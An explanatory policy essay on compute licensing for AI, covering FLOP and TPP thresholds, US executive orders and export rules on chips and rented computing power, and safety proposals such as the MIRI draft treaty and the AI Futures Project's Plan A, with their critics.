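# Compute licensing for AI and the risk of state surveillance

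## What compute licensing means and how AI hardware reaches its users

Compute licensing is a proposal to require government permission to make, buy, host or use more than a set amount of AI hardware. "Compute" means processing power. The proposal focuses on chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they cannot be copied freely and must be manufactured, shipped, housed and supplied with electricity. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that compute is unusually easy to govern because large concentrations of chips are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips, chip performance is easy to measure, and very few companies can produce them. They also warn that control over compute can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. These risks are hard to separate from licensing itself, because a government cannot enforce a licence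 without learning who holds the chips and, in most versions, something about what they do with them.

### Compute, FLOP and the size of a training run

"Compute" means both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled and the number of operations per second to its speed. Legal texts use both measures, and a reader who confuses them will misread the thresholds.

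Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using a very large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training takes far more compute than a single inference. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, of 3 x 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 x 10^11 for one inference, which means training took as much compute as a trillion inferences. With hundreds of millions of users, though, inference can use more compute in total than training. The same chips can usually do either job, so a regulator cannot tell from a count of chips alone whether their owner is building a new model or running an old one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and it is called an open-weight model.

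A law that counts training FLOP must also specify which FLOP to include, and Pistillo and colleagues find no agreed standard. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage of training on broad data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. This puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, has a TPP of 16,000. That is about the TPP of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that is now the common yardstick. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips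 Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, which gives the same 16,000 per chip. Any mixture of chips can be expressed as a number of "H100-equivalents"; a newer chip with a TPP of 32,000 would count as two.

Turning a FLOP threshold into a number of chips takes one multiplication. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

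1,000 chips x 10^15 FLOP per second x 0.4 x 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 x 10^24 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure the United States chose as a trigger in 2023, would need about 32,000 H100s for the same ninety days. The EU's figure of 10^25 would need about 3,200. These estimates assume 40% utilisation; at 30%, 10^26 FLOP would take about 43,000 chips. The length of the run affects the number more, since a developer willing to train for a full year would need only about 8,000 chips. A limit on the size of a training run therefore applies to different developers than a limit on the size of a cluster (a group of chips linked to work as one machine), and a regulator who wants to stop the run by controlling the chips has to set the chip limit well below the ninety-day figure.

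### Reporting, registration, customer checks and licensing

In public debate, people tend to use "licensing" for any rule involving large amounts of compute. The word covers four different duties, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the government says nothing.

| Duty | What it involves | If the government does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A developer or owner tells the government what it is doing or plans to do | The activity goes ahead |
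| Registration | An owner enters its chips, data centre or model in an official list and keeps the entry current | The activity goes ahead once the entry is complete |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) check | A seller or cloud provider establishes who its customer is and who owns that customer | The sale goes ahead; the government may never see the file |
| Licensing | An applicant asks for permission in advance | The activity has to wait |

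A register is in practice a licensing system, whatever it is called, if officials can remove owners from it and unregistered ownership is an offence.

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from two groups but gave it no power to refuse a training run (Federal Register, 2023). The order is nonetheless the measure people most often mistake for a licensing scheme. Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, powerful general models had to report their current and planned training, their security measures, who held the model weights, and their safety test results. By default, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster had to report its existence,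 location and total computing power. The default threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, or about 100,000 H100s by the arithmetic above. A developer could therefore have crossed the 10^26 line using a third of a reportable cluster.

The order also outlined a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. It directed the department to propose rules requiring those companies to report any foreign customer training a large model and to make their foreign resellers verify who was opening accounts. The minimum file would include the customer's name and address, means and source of payment, email and telephone contacts, and the internet addresses used to access the account, with the date and time of each access, but not the content of the customer's work.

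Actual rules combine these duties. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for getting a licence to export certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). Among other conditions, the recipient must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks strict enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, an independent laboratory must review every shipment, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

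### From chip design to cloud customer

A licence could apply at several points between a chip's design and its use. Nvidia, in California, designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC or a specialist contractor then packages the chips by cutting up the wafers and mounting the chips together with fast memory. Equipment makers build the packaged chips into servers, and a data-centre operator installs the servers by the thousand and connects them. The operator may use the servers itself or rent them to cloud customers, some of whom resell access to others. China has a parallel chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and SMIC is the main domestic manufacturer. American permission matters less to that chain, except where it depends on foreign equipment. Beijing would have to issue any licence covering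 the chain's products inside China.

Licensing at the factory would involve very few applicants because, as Heim and colleagues point out, several steps in the chain, including chip design and fabrication, belong to a small number of firms and often to just one. A factory licence would control how many chips exist and who may order them, but it would not show how they are later used. The United States already has a partial version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, recounts that a January 2025 rule applied a presumption to fabricators and packaging firms exporting certain advanced chips, which they could overcome by, for instance, showing that the bureau had approved the designer. Under the current version, described in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the newest export rule, these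 firms need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.

Licensing the buyer, or the data centre that houses the chips, would let the authorities know where the hardware is. There would be more applicants than if factories were licensed, but still a manageable number if the threshold stayed in the thousands of chips. A licence can also cover how a machine is used after it is sold. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 export rule can require a new authorisation for chips already in a foreign data centre if the operator starts renting more than the permitted amount of power to Chinese companies.

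Cloud customers and developers of large training runs are at the end of the supply chain. Rules for them come closest to regulating the making of a particular model, which is what a safety regulator cares about, and also reach developers who own no chips. These rules require the most information, because someone has to distinguish a large training run from a large weather simulation or a chatbot serving many users. Heim and colleagues suggest KYC checks only for direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud capacity, and expect these checks to place almost no privacy burden on consumers. That expectation seems fair if the threshold is thousands of chips, but less so as the threshold falls.

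### From the proposals of 2023 to the return of the question in 2026

The idea entered mainstream policy in 2023, through proposals traced by Pistillo and colleagues. In May of that year, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, or of "resources like compute", as a starting point for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the same week, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best available way to decide which models to regulate. Gillian Hadfield and co-authors called for a national registry of large models in July, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC checks by compute providers in October. Executive Order 14110 followed within the month. In March 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield noted in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that no model had yet reached the order's threshold of 10^26 operations,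 while three or four already exceeded the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, above which developers have extra duties. The EU adopted that act in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a 10^26 threshold the same year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its reporting thresholds, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

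For more than a year the American debate was almost entirely about exports, but it widened again in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider group of trusted partners receives them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities, so the definition doesn't depend on FLOP. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. That clause covers models, not hardware, and only limits how officials may interpret that section, so it doesn't ban compute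 licensing. Five weeks later the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), whose "Plan A" recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by controlling compute. In November the Commerce Department extended export licensing to computing power that foreign data centres rent out to Chinese companies.

### Export licences and the ownership of chips at home

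The November rule requires licences in the full sense, permission in advance, for AI hardware, but it is not compute licensing as advocates and opponents usually mean the term. An export licence governs the movement of goods to a foreign country, and sometimes what happens to them there. A company in Texas that buys 50,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas exports nothing, so it needs no export licence. It will need building permits and a power contract, as a car factory would, but no federal official has to approve the amount of compute.

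As of December 2026, no country appears to require a licence for owning AI chips on its own territory, though this is hard to confirm across so many legal systems. The closest measures require only disclosure. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, required American cluster owners to file reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

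For a buyer outside the United States, the distinction can seem small. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists Malaysia among five countries that can now receive advanced chips only under an American licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian firm that wants a cluster of Nvidia chips must therefore wait for a government's permission, although the permission comes from Washington and Malaysian law plays no part in it.

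## The case for licensing compute to limit dangerous AI

The export licence that a Malaysian buyer now needs is meant to keep computing power away from China. People who want licensing for safety want to stop anyone, including a Texas company using chips it bought in Texas, from building a model that could help its users kill large numbers of people or that its developers could not control. They want to stop it before training begins because they doubt anyone could repair the damage afterwards.

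### Why the argument starts with hardware

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and seventeen co-authors set out the standard version of the argument in a 2024 report. They start from scaling laws, which researchers have found in many areas of AI: a model gets better at its training task, by a predictable amount, as its developer uses more compute to train it. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years before the report, doubling about every six months. If a model's ability depends this heavily on compute, a government could limit how capable models become by rationing compute.

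Governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Heim and colleagues describe hardware as detectable, quantifiable and excludable, meaning that inspectors can find and count it and governments can withhold it. The first two properties are enough for a reporting requirement like the one in Executive Order 14110. Excludability matters most for licensing, because a government must also be able to refuse applicants access to chips. The concentrated supply chain makes refusal practical, since a government can enforce it with the cooperation of a few chip firms instead of policing thousands of buyers.

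All this is about whether control would work. The reason for wanting it lies in the kind of harm the authors have in mind. Most law waits for harm and then punishes whoever caused it, and Heim and colleagues think that is probably right for many of the harms AI could do. But a catastrophe could be so large that no company could pay for it, and for such cases they accept control in advance. They write about limiting access to compute and do not propose a general licence. Taken the rest of the way, the argument runs roughly like this:

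1. Some AI models could cause harm that nobody could repair or pay for.
2. Building such a model takes a very large amount of compute.
3. Governments can find, count and withhold large amounts of compute.
4. So governments should require permission for large amounts of compute, and refuse it when the risk is too high.

The claim most open to doubt is that dangerous models need a lot of compute, and Heim and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task with fewer than 10^23 training operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A specialised model with a dangerous skill might need just as little compute. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models, so Heim and colleagues conclude that compute controls suit risks that come from a few very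 large models.

A related problem is that better chips and algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Suppose the requirement halves every year (the true rate is disputed). A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, or about 32,000 H100s for ninety days, would take about 3 x 10^24 FLOP in five years, and 1,000 H100s could train it in the same time. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as extra compute still buys a better model, the best models at any date will come from the few developers with the most hardware, and a government can still regulate those developers. But licensing only the leading developers would not stop others from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a virus, once that takes little compute. A regulator worried about a fixed danger would have to lower the threshold year after year.

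Heim and colleagues also describe how hardware might enforce a refusal. Manufacturers could build chips that form fast connections with only a small number of other chips, so that a buyer could not assemble thousands of them into one training cluster. No such chips existed when they wrote. A more speculative idea is to give several parties a cryptographic key each, so that a very large training run could begin only if enough of them agreed. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, called permissive action links.

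The report attaches conditions to these proposals. It recommends exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, reviewing any threshold regularly, and limiting by law which controls a regulator may impose and what information it may demand. It also suggests judicial review, inspectors inside the agency, protection for whistleblowers and public reports. It warns that companies will try to capture the regulator and that some officials will see a chance for corruption. It asks readers to be suspicious of the report itself, because several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI developers. These conditions would keep a licensing scheme narrow, but later proposals accept much more intrusion because their proponents think the danger is greater and nearer.

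### Three stronger proposals

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international treaty. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The AI Futures Project published "Plan A" in July 2026.

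| | Aguirre | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Operators of large linked clusters | Developers of mid-sized training runs; states must also declare their clusters | Chip factories, buyers, resellers and data centres |
| Above what amount | Clusters of 10^18 FLOP per second; no training run above 10^27 FLOP and no system running above 10^20 FLOP per second | Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents; oversight of training from 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24 | All specialised AI chips, under a ceiling on capabilities that both powers raise together |
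| Who decides | A national regulator, later an international agency | An international agency | The United States and China, by negotiation |
| What happens on breach | The cluster stops when nobody renews its permission | Other states may act against the violator, by force in the last resort | Either power can halt the other's chips |

Under Aguirre's proposal, a large cluster reports to a remote overseer how much computation it has done and requests permission to do more. By adding up the permissions granted, the regulator can see when a training run is approaching the cap and stop it by withholding the next one. Permission becomes necessary at about 1,000 H100 chips, and a run at the 10^27 cap would occupy about 320,000 of them for ninety days. The separate limit on running a model, equal to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, addresses the risk that a developer could stay within the training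 cap and then run the finished system extremely fast or in an enormous number of copies.

MIRI's training cap of 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Three or four models had already passed 10^25 FLOP by March 2024, so under the treaty nobody could lawfully train a new model on that scale. The low cap explains why the registration threshold is only 16 H100s. About 320 H100s could complete a forbidden run in ninety days, and a register that covered only clusters of thousands of chips would miss them. An owner who stayed at 16 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would need about five years to reach the cap. The low threshold means supervising many more people, because 16 H100s fill just two ordinary AI servers, which are within reach of a university department.

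The treaty's drafters worry more about chip factories than about chips. According to the commentary on *Article VI* in the version published online, chip sales between member states would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chip-making equipment would not. AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory keeps producing them, and a country could join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw. *Article VII* commits members to continuous checks at every declared cluster. Inspectors might use tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and devices on the chips themselves. They might also rerun a sample of the declared work at the agency's own facility to verify the operator's report. The drafters concede that such checks could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think a race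 to superintelligence would be worse.

### How Plan A would license chips

*AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion of the scenario, lists the scenario's six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They wrote it as a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and everyone else behaves as they expect real governments would. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the design in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself.

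In the story, American officials in the late 2020s are frightened by the pace of AI, but their analysts warn that China will overtake the United States if it slows down alone. The president therefore proposes joint regulation. Because neither side trusts the other, the deal has to hold even if each government tries as hard as it can to cheat. Both governments instruct the few firms that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check. They also trace nearly all the chips already in use (Alexander reports an estimate of 98.5%) and move them to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Each government can then see what nearly all of the other country's AI hardware is doing.

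Alexander lists the rules in a later essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories, buyers and data centres must all register and accept inspections. Buyers need further permission to resell chips. Data centres must be very secure against cyber-attack, and those that train models must enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. It must also be possible to prove that data centres are running the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. That software may not be ready when the deal begins, so cruder kill switches would be used until it is.

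The scheme does not cover phones and laptops. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer devices looked likely to reach about twice its present level, Plan A would consider tradable limits on output, or redesigned chips that cannot train AI.

The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities as fast as they judge safe. In the story, they stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and spend the remaining years using those systems to learn how to make more powerful ones trustworthy. Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. Treaties weaken over time, and New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A secret project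 running on undeclared chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat more than ten years. And if dangerous training can one day be done on an ordinary university's hardware, no government will be able to verify anything.

Plan A lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing. According to an exchange under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the AI Futures Project's researchers, this is because a secret project can copy a better algorithm from the open literature but can't get a data centre that way. Plan A therefore aims for progress to come mostly from larger training runs in inspected buildings, and tries to hold back improvements in algorithms. The same post reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra hardware "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, companies could use all those chips to quickly do the research that the deal had prevented. Plan A guards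 against this with kill switches. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from 80,000 Hours, says that if the deal broke down, the computing power added since the deal would be destroyed using switches that the rival controls.

A contributor to the scenario, writing in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, would rather restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve. He thinks this could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The post on further research also lists easier enforcement as an advantage of limiting compute. That seems right to me in principle, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can spot an improvement in an algorithm, which may consist of a few lines that look like any others. But slower growth in compute would mean less of the economic abundance that Plan A offers both countries as a reason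 to sign.

### Why its authors expect it to spread power

Plan A would give two governments control of nearly all AI hardware, but it predicts that this would concentrate power less than a race that somebody wins. In Alexander's account, if people keep control of AI at all, one company will probably pull far ahead in the present race and take over much of the work people are now paid to do. Its government would then merge with it or seize it, or the company would overthrow the government. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases.

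The shared ceiling removes the advantage of being first, since the leader has to wait there while others catch up. 80,000 Hours explains that companies would have to disclose the designs and training methods of their frontier models, along with their techniques for making the models behave as intended. Companies would keep their weights private, and Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models, but a rival with enough chips could still build something comparable from the published research. Countries that join the deal would receive a share of compute. According to Alexander, Plan A forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. He adds that a decade of development in public view would give legislatures and voters time to respond.

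The result depends on keeping these parts together. A ceiling without published research would protect the companies already near it, and published research is of little use to a country without chips. Alexander himself doubts that a less idealistic government would adopt the whole package. It might ban new open-weight models and drop the duty to publish. He is also unsure that foreign companies would offer Americans an escape from censorship at home, because they generally comply when the US government orders them to block American users.

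A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the deal has a different weakness. It becomes possible only once American leaders believe that superintelligence is close and extremely dangerous, and leaders who believed that would have strong reasons to take over the AI companies. The commenter thinks they could already do so legally under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. I found no good answer to this objection in the published exchanges.

 

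Openness also has a drawback, since published discoveries reach secret projects too. One participant in the discussion of the announcement instead wants security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. The AI Futures Project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

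### Who decides what a licence permits

Inspectors can report that a data centre is testing a new training method, but somebody then has to decide whether to allow it. Critics think Plan A is least helpful with that decision. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argues this in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), using an episode from the scenario itself.

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning new skills after its release. This would have huge commercial value, but it would also undermine the safety rules, which rely on testing a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American regulators want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after both men shout and make threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The general rule in the scenario is that a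 training practice is outlawed worldwide once most countries consider it dangerous, with the opinions of powerful countries counting for more.

1a3orn considers this half a deal because Plan A details how each power would watch the other's chips and could destroy them, but has almost nothing on how the two would settle a disagreement before then. Agreements usually limit what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to produce outcomes that differ from what the stronger country could have forced on the weaker one. Under Plan A, each government would know more about what the other was doing but would bargain with the same threats as before. The governments in the story repeatedly make wise decisions, but 1a3orn sees no reason to expect them from such bargaining.

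1a3orn also doubts that the gap would be easy to fill. With two members, every serious dispute is a tie. If other countries had the casting vote, Washington or Beijing could lose, and neither is likely to accept that. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, finds the same conflict in the terms of the deal. Access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up would attract Beijing, and Washington would probably refuse them for that reason. If the terms preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would regard the deal as containment.

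Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He invited 1a3orn to propose a better institution and said the team would gladly adopt one that worked. He argued that even without one, published research and the mutual power to destroy compute would significantly improve on the present situation, in which governments have neither.

He may be right about that, but 1a3orn questions whether anyone would sign. Either country's leader would be giving a rival the means to cripple the national economy, in return for protection against a danger that is still diffuse and uncertain. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' hardware. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal, because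 radar can detect a missile launch, whereas warnings about AI would come from experts who often disagree about what they are seeing.

The lack of a procedure is more serious because Plan A's ceiling rises. The two governments would have to reach a new agreement each time they raised it, and whenever a company invented a technique that the existing rules did not cover. A fixed limit such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP leaves much less to negotiate, but it forbids far more, and somebody would still have to revise it as algorithms improved. The MIRI draft at least assigns part of this work to a technical secretariat, which under Article VII chooses and updates the inspection methods, following a process set out elsewhere in the treaty.

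Licensing would also need an authority in each country to deal with the companies that apply. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team is especially uncertain about American domestic governance, including the structure of AI regulation, and asks people with more political expertise to improve that part of the scenario.

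## The case for licensing compute to protect national security, and the rules now in force

Plan A does not specify which US agency would license compute domestically. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already licenses compute exports and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

### Why the security argument extends to rented chips

The security argument starts from the same premise as the safety argument, that more compute makes more capable models, but it is about what a hostile government would do with them. In the preamble to its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists the development of weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, targeted disruption of computer systems, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The bureau wants to restrict computing power for running models as well as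 for training them. A state that has obtained a good model without training it still needs chips to run thousands of copies.

The national security case needs less proof than the safety case in one respect. Because military strength is relative, officials need to show only that China would be stronger with the chips than without them, not that any particular model is dangerous. But they do have to assume that refusing the chips slows China down instead of shifting its orders to Huawei, and that civilian companies' computing power would end up serving the army or the intelligence services. American rules mostly build in the second assumption, because they sort customers by where they are headquartered. A Chinese games studio and a Chinese weapons laboratory face the same threshold under the November rule, though other controls may treat the laboratory more harshly.

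Controls on chip shipments also leave a gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as Washington tightened its restrictions on China. An October 2023 rule prohibited unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore appeared able to rent time on them in nearby countries.

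Chinese firms were renting large amounts of computing power, if Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is right. In a January 2025 discussion, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, he said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024, and he attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese firms. These are one analyst's spoken estimates, but they explain why officials stopped treating the cloud as a side issue. A developer in Beijing that rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia can train the same model as one that owns them, so restricting only chip sales takes a customer from the American seller without depriving the developer of compute.

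Renting chips is not quite as good as owning them, because the operator can end the contract and a military would be unwise to run secret work in a foreign company's data center. The gap in the rules therefore matters most for training commercial models that the Chinese state might later use, and less for the most sensitive military work.

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based firm, brought the problem into the news. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the firm provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the November rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The two activities need different remedies: smuggling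 breaks the existing rules and might be exposed by tracking chips, while renting out computing power appeared to comply with those rules, so stopping it took a new one.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to case-by-case sales in China

The Biden administration had tried to deal with both problems by requiring licences for chip exports to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It sorted more than 100 countries into tiers. Certain allies were exempt, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported, and small orders such as a university's would need no licence. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. A buyer that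 could not get the chips would therefore also have had trouble getting such a model to run on the chips it had.

BIS never enforced the rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department dropped it that week, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* adds that the department promised a replacement without saying what would be in it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure during this time whether parts of the rule that merely codified older guidance still applied.

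In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips to buyers in China and Macau. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of it and that making more for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for the United States. These two conditions apply alongside the cap on volume and the customer checks described earlier, and they do more to protect American buyers from shortages than to protect against Chinese AI models.

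According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the recipient must show that its security procedures are adequate, and the independent laboratory must verify the chip's performance through tests in the United States. Scott Alexander's list of Plan A's rules includes some of the same conditions, such as secure premises and control over who gets the chips. But the American laboratory checks what an H200 can do before it leaves, whereas Plan A's inspectors would keep checking what it was doing after it arrived, and either country could halt it.

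In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted and then withdrew a broader scheme with tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, which are newer and much more powerful Nvidia chips. Eight months later BIS issued a narrower rule aimed at renting compute.

### The trigger of 12 million TPP

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, so it already binds companies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. American regulations now use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI under an executive order on terminology, so the rule's term for AI chips is "SI semiconductors".

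A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre that it knows provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from a restricted country. At 16,000 TPP per H100, the threshold equals 750 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as Macau and two dozen places under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Of these, only China has an AI industry large enough for the threshold to matter much.

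At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 x 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. A company whose rental stays under the limit therefore couldn't train a leading model, but it could train a useful smaller one or serve many users. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let a company order more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the old allowance applied to chips a buyer received for any purpose, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that restricted companies use. A French data centre with 50,000 H100s and no Chinese customers would far exceed the old allowance, but none of its computing power would count towards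 the new threshold.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings. BIS adds up the power at "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight describe as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pooled resource. But BIS counts the total separately for each site or linked group of sites, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators, 14,000 in all, with no licence. It would not have one cluster for a big training run, but it could run a lot of finished models.

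The law firms' summaries also leave it unclear how to count several small customers. WilmerHale describes a combined total of access for all companies within the rule's scope, while Katten advises operators to track the amount for each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold on the first reading and stay well below it on the second. The comment period is meant to settle such details, but operators have to comply in the meantime.

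### Ownership, knowledge and changes of use

A data centre in Frankfurt might own 4,000 H100s and rent 600 of them, or 9.6 million TPP, to a Singapore company. If that company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the rental counts towards the limit. Renting it another 200 chips would bring the total to 12.8 million, so the operator would need permission from the US government first. This applies even though the operator bought the chips lawfully, keeps them in the same racks and may never have dealt with an American exporter. BIS regulates the rental by treating the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already covers. WilmerHale adds that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

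The requirement applies to exports and to transfers inside foreign countries, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. If ByteDance's American cloud contracts are as large as Patel said, this is a considerable gap in a rule meant to keep American computing power away from Chinese developers.

As well as ownership by a restricted company, the rule covers computing power supplied "for" such a company through somebody else. The preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, extends this to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Read literally, the last of these could cover a Paris developer that rents a large cluster and sells a bank in Shanghai access to its chatbot. A supplier can often learn who owns a data centre's tenant from company records, but it must ask about the tenant's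 business to learn whom the tenant builds models for.

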